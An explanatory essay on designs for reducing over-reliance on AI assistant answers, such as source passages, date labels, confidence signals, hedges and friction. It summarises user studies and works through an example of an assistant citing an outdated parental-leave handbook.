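The employee with the parental-leave question needs about six minutes to open the handbook and find the right paragraph. If the assistant printed that paragraph under its answer, she could compare the two in ten seconds. Acting on a wrong answer would lose her five hours, so a ten-second check that caught every error would be worth making even if only one answer in 1,800 were wrong.

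But the paragraph also gives 12 weeks, so this check wouldn't expose the error. A design can make checking easier, or it can add information, such as the document's date, that makes a check more likely to reveal an error. It can also stop some wrong answers before anyone reads them.

| Design | Errors it can catch | Effect on "12 weeks" from the 2023 handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage beside the claim | Misreadings and unsupported claims | Seems to confirm it |
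| Separate evidence for each claim | Unsupported parts of a long answer | Seems to confirm it, unless the current policy is also among the sources |
| Sources above the answer | Irrelevant or visibly old sources | Exposes it if she notices the year in the title |
| Date, owner and version | Outdated sources | Exposes it |
| Retrieval rule that drops superseded files | Outdated sources | Prevents it |
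| Automatic support check | Unsupported claims | Passes it |
| Declining when retrieval is weak | Answers without a good source | Lets it through, because the handbook matches the question well |

### Passages, whole documents and explanations

Some people who check citations want to see the source beside the claim. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 178 of 203 peer reviewers named lack of time as an obstacle, and 28 suggested easier access to sources, such as a pop-up card or a sidebar. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time, which suggests that these users prefer a quick preview.

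A short passage can leave out something important, though, such as a condition in the next paragraph.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared passages with whole documents and with a model's explanations. They asked 162 American adults to vet answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers about details such as where a study took place and what it found. The AI's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. They used these wrong answers about 30% of the time.

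The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each kind of help. One group could open the whole article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The last group saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
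| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Passages cut the time people took by 28% without a significant loss of accuracy. Explanations cut it by 45%, and the differences in overall accuracy between the three groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). But most of the answers were right, so someone who accepted nearly all of them would still score well. On the wrong answers alone, people with explanations did significantly worse than either of the other groups.

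The published averages show roughly how much worse. If exactly 30% of answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted was 0.5 + (*A* − *C*)/0.6, where *A* is the share of all answers they accepted and *C* is the share of their judgments that were correct. The last two columns apply the resulting rates to an AI that gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Help | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 | Right answers rejected per 1,000 |
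|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 26% | 26 | 82 |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 19 | 143 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 60 | 17 |

The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was about 65 points with either the article or the passages, and under 40 with explanations. So compared with the article, passages saved time but didn't make people any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They made people more inclined to reject both. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it.

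If people kept the same habits with the more accurate AI, people given explanations would make the fewest total mistakes, because they would reject so few right answers. But they would also accept more than twice as many wrong answers as people given the whole article. An organisation that cares most about catching wrong answers should still prefer the passages or the article.

In an exploratory analysis, the kind of answer mattered too. For short answers, such as a location, the researchers found no difference in accuracy between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, who accepted far more answers than anyone else. People with passages also seemed less accurate than those with the whole article, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.08).

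Nearly everyone in the results had opened the help, because the researchers excluded articles on which people hadn't used it. The study therefore shows what people notice once they open the help, but little about how many would open it at work. The articles were also always right. If they had been wrong, like the old handbook, all three kinds of help would probably have misled people.

An earlier experiment found a similar problem with explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as misleading as possible. Participants saw the claim alone or with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both, or arguments for and against the claim. The verdicts in the explanations were right 78% of the time.

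| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and an explanation with citations | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but they took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with explanations. Arguing both sides protected people from wrong explanations, but it also removed much of the benefit of right ones.

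Showing passages together with an explanation is the closest to a cited answer that shows its evidence. People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but they did worse when the explanation was wrong than people who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, this difference could be chance, but it suggests that a persuasive wrong answer can undo some of the benefit of showing evidence.

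This is a reason to show the sources before the prose, as Kim and colleagues suggest. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's fact-checks and could open the evidence in the same window. They said the evidence was the most useful information they had, but used it less when the AI also gave a written explanation. Neither study varied the order, so neither shows that putting the sources first would help. With the sources first, the employee asking about leave would see the title "Employee Handbook 2023" before she read "12 weeks".

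### Separate evidence for each claim

A long answer can contain a dozen claims, and a citation at the end of a paragraph doesn't show which of them the source supports. Software can split the answer into individual claims and match each one to a passage in the source.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for questions about scientific papers. The system also splits the papers into claims, so it can list relevant points that the answer left out. On the leave question, such a list could show that the answer omitted a condition about length of service, which quoting the supporting sentence would not show.

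In a test of PaperTrail, 26 NASA researchers and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts about missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler interface that showed the source text when they clicked on a sentence. They trusted the language model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), but kept about as much of its draft. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

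PaperTrail's extra detail made people warier but didn't change how much they edited. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people may have had less attention for editing because they were learning a new interface in limited time. The study measured editing by counting changed words, so it can't show whether people with PaperTrail removed more errors.

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that sorts excerpts into those that support a claim and those that contradict it. The interface searches every source cited in the answer, because the source beside a sentence often isn't the only relevant one. When an excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can open excerpts from that paper too.

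Fifteen students used this interface for one claim and a chatbot that answers questions about papers for another. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool each student had used scored the rewritten claims higher for factual correctness after the interface (4.13) than after the chatbot (3.07). The researchers used a slow, partly manual process, so these results show what the design might achieve rather than what a product could deliver today.

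For the leave question, the employee would see 12 weeks and 16 weeks side by side if the answer cites both the handbook and the current policy, but she would see no contradiction if it cites only the handbook. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest also searching for evidence on all sides of a claim, which might find the current policy.

Evidence can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a display for web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. A link to a shopping site may open the page without the filters the agent used, so the display recreates the page as the agent saw it and highlights the relevant parts. The 14 participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach correct answers with the display, and 168 seconds with only links and a log of the agent's steps.

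When the agent was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 19 of 28 trials (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, much as the employee might see "12 weeks" highlighted in the handbook and check no further.

### Choosing the better of two answers

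*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested whether information about sources helps people recognise the better of two RAG answers. Twenty-one online workers made 300 comparisons covering 30 questions. The worse answer covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory without documents. People chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing one of three kinds of explanation.

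| Explanation | Added to the better answer | Added to the worse answer | Switches to the better answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | A list of supporting passages | A notice that it had no traceable origin | 23 |
| Factual grounding | Passages linked to each statement | A notice that no references supported it | 27 |
| Coverage | A note that it covered several aspects | A note of what it might have missed | 19 |

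People chose the better answer in 84 of the 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with an accurate explanation of each answer's weaknesses. This is a large improvement, but they still failed to choose the better answer 45% of the time.

The study can't rank the three explanations because the counts are close, each kind appeared with different questions, and six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The paper's introduction calls source attribution the strongest influence on trust, although factual grounding led to more switches.

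The workers' comments also show that some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Specific examples made answers seem trustworthy whether or not they were factual. Some people dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, and others relied on what they already knew. "12 weeks" could appeal to people because it, too, is clear, specific and easy to act on.

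Łajewska and Balog also knew in advance which answer was worse, so they could label it. An assistant in real use has to detect a weakness in its answer before it can warn users.

### Dates, owners and versions

A label beside the leave answer could read "Employee Handbook, 2023 edition. Replaced by the Family Care Policy. Owner: personnel department." The employee would see that the source had been replaced without reading the passage, and she would know whom to ask. The year alone would help less, because a policy from 2023 may still be in force.

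The software also has to use the date each policy took effect. Computers usually record when someone last saved a file, so if a personnel officer corrected a spelling mistake in the old handbook last week, its file would look newer than the current policy.

With this information, a retrieval rule can drop any file whose replacement is already in force, which excludes the handbook before the model writes anything. But the assistant might still miss the current policy because of its unusual wording, and the next best match might be last year's support ticket, which has the same wrong figure. A recorded link from the handbook to its replacement lets the system find the current policy and add it to the prompt, however it is worded.

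The rule needs exceptions. Someone whose leave began under the old policy may need the old terms. If the new policy replaces only the handbook's chapter on leave, dropping the whole handbook would also remove rules on expenses or sick pay that still apply, so the personnel department would have to record versions for each chapter.

A label for a whole document can also mislead people about a sentence inside it. The positive symbol that LexisNexis gave *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* could do this, and so could an accurate "current" label on a company travel policy that still quotes last year's leave allowance.

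### Declining to answer

An assistant can decline to answer when it finds no good source, but it needs a way to recognise that the sources are poor. The formula that Lewis and colleagues used turns the retrieval scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a passage that matches the question poorly can still get a high probability if the others are worse. The assistant has to look at the scores before this conversion, or test separately whether the passages answer the question.

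The old handbook would pass both tests. Declining to answer is more useful once the system has excluded the handbook. If the assistant then finds only an old support ticket, it can reply that it found no current policy on parental leave and give the personnel office's number.

Declining also loses some right answers. In Si and colleagues' data, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the 200 claims. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 80.4% of those claims and on 67.6% of the 37 with incomplete evidence. Declining to judge those 37 would have avoided about 12 wrong verdicts and lost about 25 right ones.

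This probably overstates how many correct answers an office assistant would lose by declining when it lacks evidence. A guess about a true-or-false claim is right half the time, while a guess about the number of weeks of leave is usually wrong. But a working system wouldn't know exactly which questions lacked evidence, and would sometimes decline when it had enough.

An assistant that has no evidence could still answer and make that lack obvious. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from "domain knowledge". HANSEL would show no evidence pages for that answer, which could prompt the user to look further.

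### Automatic support checks and "verified" badges

A support checker compares each claim with its source and removes or marks the claims that fail. But it can pass an unsupported claim or fail a supported one.

Simple text matching can give a wrong answer a high score and a correct answer a low one. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool that measures how closely an answer's text matches the source document and displays the strength of the match. Suppose a policy states, "Employees receive 16 weeks of parental leave." An answer that changed only "16" to "12" would match at about 98%. The correct answer "New parents can take sixteen weeks off" would score much lower. SCILIRE shows the matching paragraphs along with the score, so a person can catch such mistakes.

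Checkers that compare meanings handle rewording better, but they also make mistakes. HallOumi, the program that Agnoli and colleagues used, was stricter than human judges.

PaperTrail flags evidence in an answer only if its similarity to the source evidence falls below 0.55. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose this lenient threshold partly to avoid alert fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms start to ignore all alarms. A lenient threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more unsupported claims through.

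How the software handles a claim that fails its check matters as much. If it removes only the citation, the claim stays in the answer without a source for the reader to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect this happened with overruled cases in Westlaw's tool. If it removes the claim, it may delete a true and important condition. If it marks the claim, the reader has to decide what to do.

Many products could also mark the claims that pass the check, for example with a "verified" badge. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, 50 because the source doesn't support them and 50 because the source is outdated. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly fails 10% of the supported ones.

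| | Right answers | Wrong, source doesn't support them | Wrong, source is outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Answers with a badge | 810 | 10 | 45 |

The badge is informative, since 6.4% of answers with a badge are wrong, compared with a third of those without one. But most of the wrong answers with a badge come from outdated documents, so opening the source won't help readers catch the error.

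Suppose staff used to accept 60 of the 100 wrong answers, and 55 of the 100 now carry a badge. If staff accept 90% of the wrong answers with a badge and 30% of the others, they will accept 63, three more than before. In this example, the badge reduces over-reliance only if staff accept less than about 85% of the wrong answers that carry it. The badge has become an authority cue, even for people who would otherwise have opened the source.

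The experiment by Irons and colleagues comes close to testing such a badge. They told the explanation group, "A different AI will check the answer", but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. The researchers had instructed it to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. People trusted these explanations about as much as other groups trusted the passages or the article. But they trusted the AI that wrote the answers much more, and they accepted about 60% of its wrong answers.

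The experiment can't separate the effect of promising a check from the effect of the reasons in the explanations. A badge with no reasons might persuade people less, but it would also give them less to examine. When Si and colleagues' participants rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself, which the single word "Verified" can't do. A label such as "Matches Employee Handbook 2023" would at least show the employee which document the software had compared with the answer.

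## Confidence signals, friction and warnings

Some designs try to make people read an answer more carefully without adding evidence to it. An assistant can show how confident it is, make people do something before they use the answer, or warn them that it makes mistakes. Any of these may lower trust, but it helps only if it widens the acceptance gap.

### What people think a confidence label means

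Warren and colleagues studied confidence labels through interviews with eight young chatbot users, a survey of 1,000 American adults and the 5,151-person experiment described earlier. Four of the six authors list Meta, which has its own chatbot, as an affiliation. The European Union co-funded the research.

In one interview study, every participant wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

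Suppose the leave assistant marks its answer of "12 weeks" as 95% confident. That figure is reasonable if it measures how closely the answer follows the handbook, but it will mislead an employee who reads it as a 95% chance of getting 12 weeks off. An employee who thinks the assistant has already checked the answer probably won't open the source.

The survey covered people who used a chatbot at least monthly. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when the AI was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of verifying an answer. They more often searched online or reviewed the AI's sources. Nearly all (94.7%) said they verified answers sometimes but not always, and 38.9% said high stakes prompted them to verify.

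Of the same 1,000 people, 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, but the experiment gives reason to doubt them. Its participants came from the same polling company's panel, and each studied one answer for at least 30 seconds. On average, they rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, and their trust in the two differed by only 0.08 standard deviations. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

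### Labels that ignore whether the answer is right

Warren and colleagues put high-confidence and low-confidence signals on both right and wrong answers. High-confidence signals raised accuracy ratings by 0.15 points, about as much as being right did. The effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so the signals changed how accurate answers seemed without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

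A better signal might help. Adding the two effects together suggests that the difference in ratings would have been about 0.30 points instead of 0.15 if every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence. That is still small on a five-point scale.

The format made little difference. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher with a "high" or "low" label, and 0.16 higher with source icons, than with a percentage. No two formats differed significantly in perceived accuracy after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

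The researchers then told people whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. The type of signal no longer had a significant effect on trust. This finding offers little help in a workplace, where nobody tells the employee right after the assistant answers whether it was correct. She acts on her first impression and may discover the mistake only after she has arranged her childcare.

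Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell more after high-confidence signals (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious signals may therefore be safer. But trust can fall further when it starts higher, and people could reject right answers if more of them were marked as doubtful.

Because the experiment measured only ratings, its results can't supply an acceptance gap.

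### Signals that track errors

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and two other Microsoft researchers tested coloured confidence signals. They asked 120 people to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length, using a search tool built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements in red when the model had assigned the number a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw the red but not the green.

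The first two comparisons were easy for the model, and accuracy was high in all three groups. On the third, the model's first answer often contained wrong measurements, and 26% of people with plain answers chose the right vehicle, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Since all three groups did well on the easy comparisons, the colours almost certainly widened the acceptance gap.

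The red numbers prompted people to look again. Most people with plain answers made one query before deciding, while most people with highlighting made at least two. Average ratings of the tool's reliability were 4.1 out of 5 with plain answers, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red alone, and the differences were not statistically significant. A company that looked only for a drop in trust would therefore have missed the design's benefit.

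However, the researchers designed the experiment so that the signal would work. They put the true measurements into the model's prompt for every query except the first one in the third comparison. Wrong figures therefore tended to come with low probabilities, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right ones. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities don't always correspond to correctness.

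Highlighting had worse results in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). It reduced over-reliance but, as Warren and colleagues note, made people more likely to reject right answers. It also left them too confident in their wrong decisions.

How much a signal helps depends on how often it flags wrong answers compared with right ones. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers it flags and *r* the share of right answers it flags. If a flag lowers acceptance by *k* percentage points for either kind of answer, acceptance of wrong answers falls by *kw* and acceptance of right answers by *kr*. The acceptance gap therefore changes by

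*k*(*w* − *r*)

Suppose staff accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a flag lowers acceptance by 30 points. The figures are invented.

| Signal | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Flags wrong answers more often | 20% | 70% | 74% | 39% | 35 points |
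| Flags answers at random | 20% | 20% | 74% | 54% | 20 points |
| Never flags errors from outdated documents | 20% | 0% | 74% | 60% | 14 points |

Even the useful signal in the second row flags more right answers than wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 70 wrong answers and 180 right ones. Staff who treat every flag as proof of a mistake will throw away those 180 right answers, so the signal works better as a guide to what to check. At six minutes per answer, checking the 250 flagged answers takes 25 hours and can find up to 70 errors, or almost three per hour. Checking all 1,000 takes 100 hours and can find up to 100 errors, or one per hour.

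### Why the old handbook produces a confident answer

The last row of the table describes the parental-leave error. With the handbook's paragraph in the prompt, the model gives "12" a much higher probability than any other number before "weeks". That probability measures how well "12" fits the prompt, which doesn't mention that the policy has changed. The assistant would probably show "12" in green under the rule that Spatharioti and colleagues used.

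If the search had also found the current policy, the model would have had both "12" and "16" in its sources and might have been less sure. This kind of signal is therefore likely to fail when the search has missed the right document, which is when the employee most needs a warning. It also flags some right answers, which can make staff worse at telling those answers from outdated ones, as the fall from 20 points to 14 shows.

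### Expressing doubt in words

An assistant can also hedge, and small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

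The percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests that each phrase was judged only about 25 times. The difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could therefore be partly chance, but the one between "not sure" and "certain" is too large for that.

Design guidance from Microsoft recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to reduce over-reliance. In the experiment it cites, people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. They were right about 64% of the time when the AI never hedged, and about 73% when it hedged on half of its answers in the first person. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…" didn't make a significant difference. Because half of the AI's answers were right, these figures imply that first-person hedging widened the gap between how often people accepted right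 answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, from roughly 28 points to 46. But people who had no AI were right about 74% of the time.

The hedges in that experiment appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so by the formula they shouldn't have widened the gap. But the formula assumes that people accept or reject an answer without checking it, and these participants could look things up. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both, so seeing hedges on some answers may have made them more careful with all of them.

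A random hedge can help if it prompts people to find better evidence. If an AI tells an employee that her company offers "12 weeks" of leave, she can't find the policy on the web, so a hedge would help only if it led her to phone the personnel office or search the company's files for a newer document.

### Making people do something first

Friction is a step that someone has to complete before using an answer. A company might require staff to guess the answer first, open a source before copying any text, or confirm a particular claim. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to force people to think.

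In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these steps reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The steps most benefited people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In both studies, friction was least helpful to the people least inclined to think an answer through.

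Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested friction on 214 people reviewing a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The plans for three tasks contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to pick its most important step and consider what would happen if that step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

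People who examined assumptions over-relied the least, significantly less than people who considered a changed step, who over-relied the most. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no extra step. The claim in the paper's summary that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than this comparison supports.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. Examining assumptions made accurate feedback significantly less likely than having no extra step. But the four groups are in exactly the reverse of their order in the first analysis, and the tasks with mistakes, which people had found harder, now look easier. The second analysis may have counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. If so, it would be evidence that examining assumptions helps, but Ghosh and colleagues don't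 discuss this possibility.

The extra steps didn't significantly increase the overall workload people reported. People rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either one alone, but doing both didn't significantly reduce over-reliance, so staff feedback is a poor way to choose between prompts.

For the leave question, each kind of friction would work differently:

- Asking the employee to guess first would help if she remembered a colleague taking 16 weeks, because the mismatch would give her a reason to look further. But many people ask because they have no idea.
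- Making her open the source before copying the figure would only show her "12 weeks" in the handbook.
- Asking her to confirm that the cited document is the current policy would direct her to the handbook's date, so it has the best chance of exposing the error.

These steps take time. If a confirmation takes 15 seconds and appears on all 20,000 questions that the company's staff ask in a year, it would take up about 83 hours. In the earlier example, 200 of the answers were wrong and the company lost 15 hours to each error, so the confirmation would save time overall if it prevented at least six errors.

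Habituation could remove that benefit. At an error rate of 1%, only one in 100 confirmations would be on a wrong answer, on average, and an employee may soon learn to click through without looking. The company would still pay for the 83 hours. If the confirmation appeared only on flagged answers, and the signal flagged 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, about one in 29 confirmations would be on a wrong answer and the time would fall to about 17 hours. The signal would still have to catch errors from outdated documents, perhaps by using the documents' dates instead of the model's confidence.

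Short experiments can't show whether people become habituated. Ghosh and colleagues gave each person five tasks in about an hour, and Spatharioti and colleagues gave each person three.

### Disclaimers and staff training

A standing disclaimer, like the banner in the earlier example, puts the same warning on every answer, so it leaves the gap unchanged. Like random hedges, it could still help by prompting people to check. But it gives them no reason to check one answer rather than another, and regular users have probably stopped reading it.

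The experiment by Warren and colleagues offers some indirect evidence about warnings. Every medical answer, right or wrong, ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, while the plant-care and physics answers did not. People trusted the medical answers less than the others and rated them as less accurate. Among people who saw a confidence signal, the average accuracy rating was 3.60 for medical answers, 3.73 for plant care and 3.75 for physics.

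People were about as sceptical of the right dose as of the wrong one, since the topic didn't significantly change the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers. The advice may have caused some of this scepticism, or people may be warier about medicine, but the extra caution didn't make them noticeably better at spotting the error.

Warren and colleagues also suggest, on thin evidence, that confidence signals had weaker effects on medical answers. In their test of perceived accuracy, the effect of high and low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

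Training that only tells staff to be careful will probably work like a disclaimer. Training can instead teach staff to find a specific kind of error, for example by looking for a document's date and searching for a newer version. In the acceptance model, this raises *d*, the chance that a check exposes the error.

People who have had training may still not check, as Trent Copeland didn't in *Lacey v. State Farm*, but one case can't show how well training usually works. A company could find out by training half of its staff a few months before the rest and, in the meantime, comparing how the two groups handle the same wrong answers.

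### Testing a design with planted errors

Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users. A company can do this most directly by giving its staff some answers it knows are wrong.

The company first collects real questions from its staff and has the responsible department confirm the correct answers. It then writes a right and a wrong answer to each question, so that the wrong answers don't all fall on the hardest questions. The mistakes should resemble those the assistant makes in practice. To imitate an outdated source, the company would put the old handbook in the test collection and give the wrong answer a working citation to the page that gives 12 weeks. Other wrong answers might omit the condition about a year's service or cite a page that doesn't support the claim.

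The company randomly assigns staff to the current design or the new one and gives both groups the same mix of answers. Making half of the answers wrong provides the most information about errors, but it may make people unusually suspicious. A smaller share of wrong answers is more realistic but requires more people or questions.

Staff should use each answer in a task, such as drafting a reply to a colleague who wants to plan her leave. The company can then count how often the wrong figure appears in the replies. It should also let staff decline to answer or refer the question to the personnel office, since these are often the best responses at work. Trust ratings can go in a separate questionnaire at the end.

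The software should record whether people opened the citation, how long they spent on it, and whether they searched for other documents, because citation clicks alone can miss much of the checking people do.

Nobody should make real plans based on a planted error. The safest approach is to run the test as an exercise, tell staff beforehand that some answers will be wrong, and correct every mistake afterwards. The announcement will make people more careful, so the acceptance rates won't be reliable estimates for ordinary work. The comparison between designs will still be fair, because both groups hear the same announcement.

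The company then calculates the acceptance gap for each design. It should repeat the calculation for each kind of error, because a confidence signal could widen the gap for misread documents and narrow it for outdated ones.

Smaller improvements take more people to detect. Suppose staff accept 80% of right answers under both designs, and the new design cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 160 decisions on right answers and 160 on wrong ones for each design. If each person makes 20 decisions, half of them on wrong answers, that takes about 32 people across both designs. Detecting a cut from 60% to 50% takes about 127. These figures assume that every decision is independent, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher.

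A design that works in the first week may stop working once staff get used to it. Repeating the exercise three months later with new questions would show whether they still read the confirmation or have learned to click through it.
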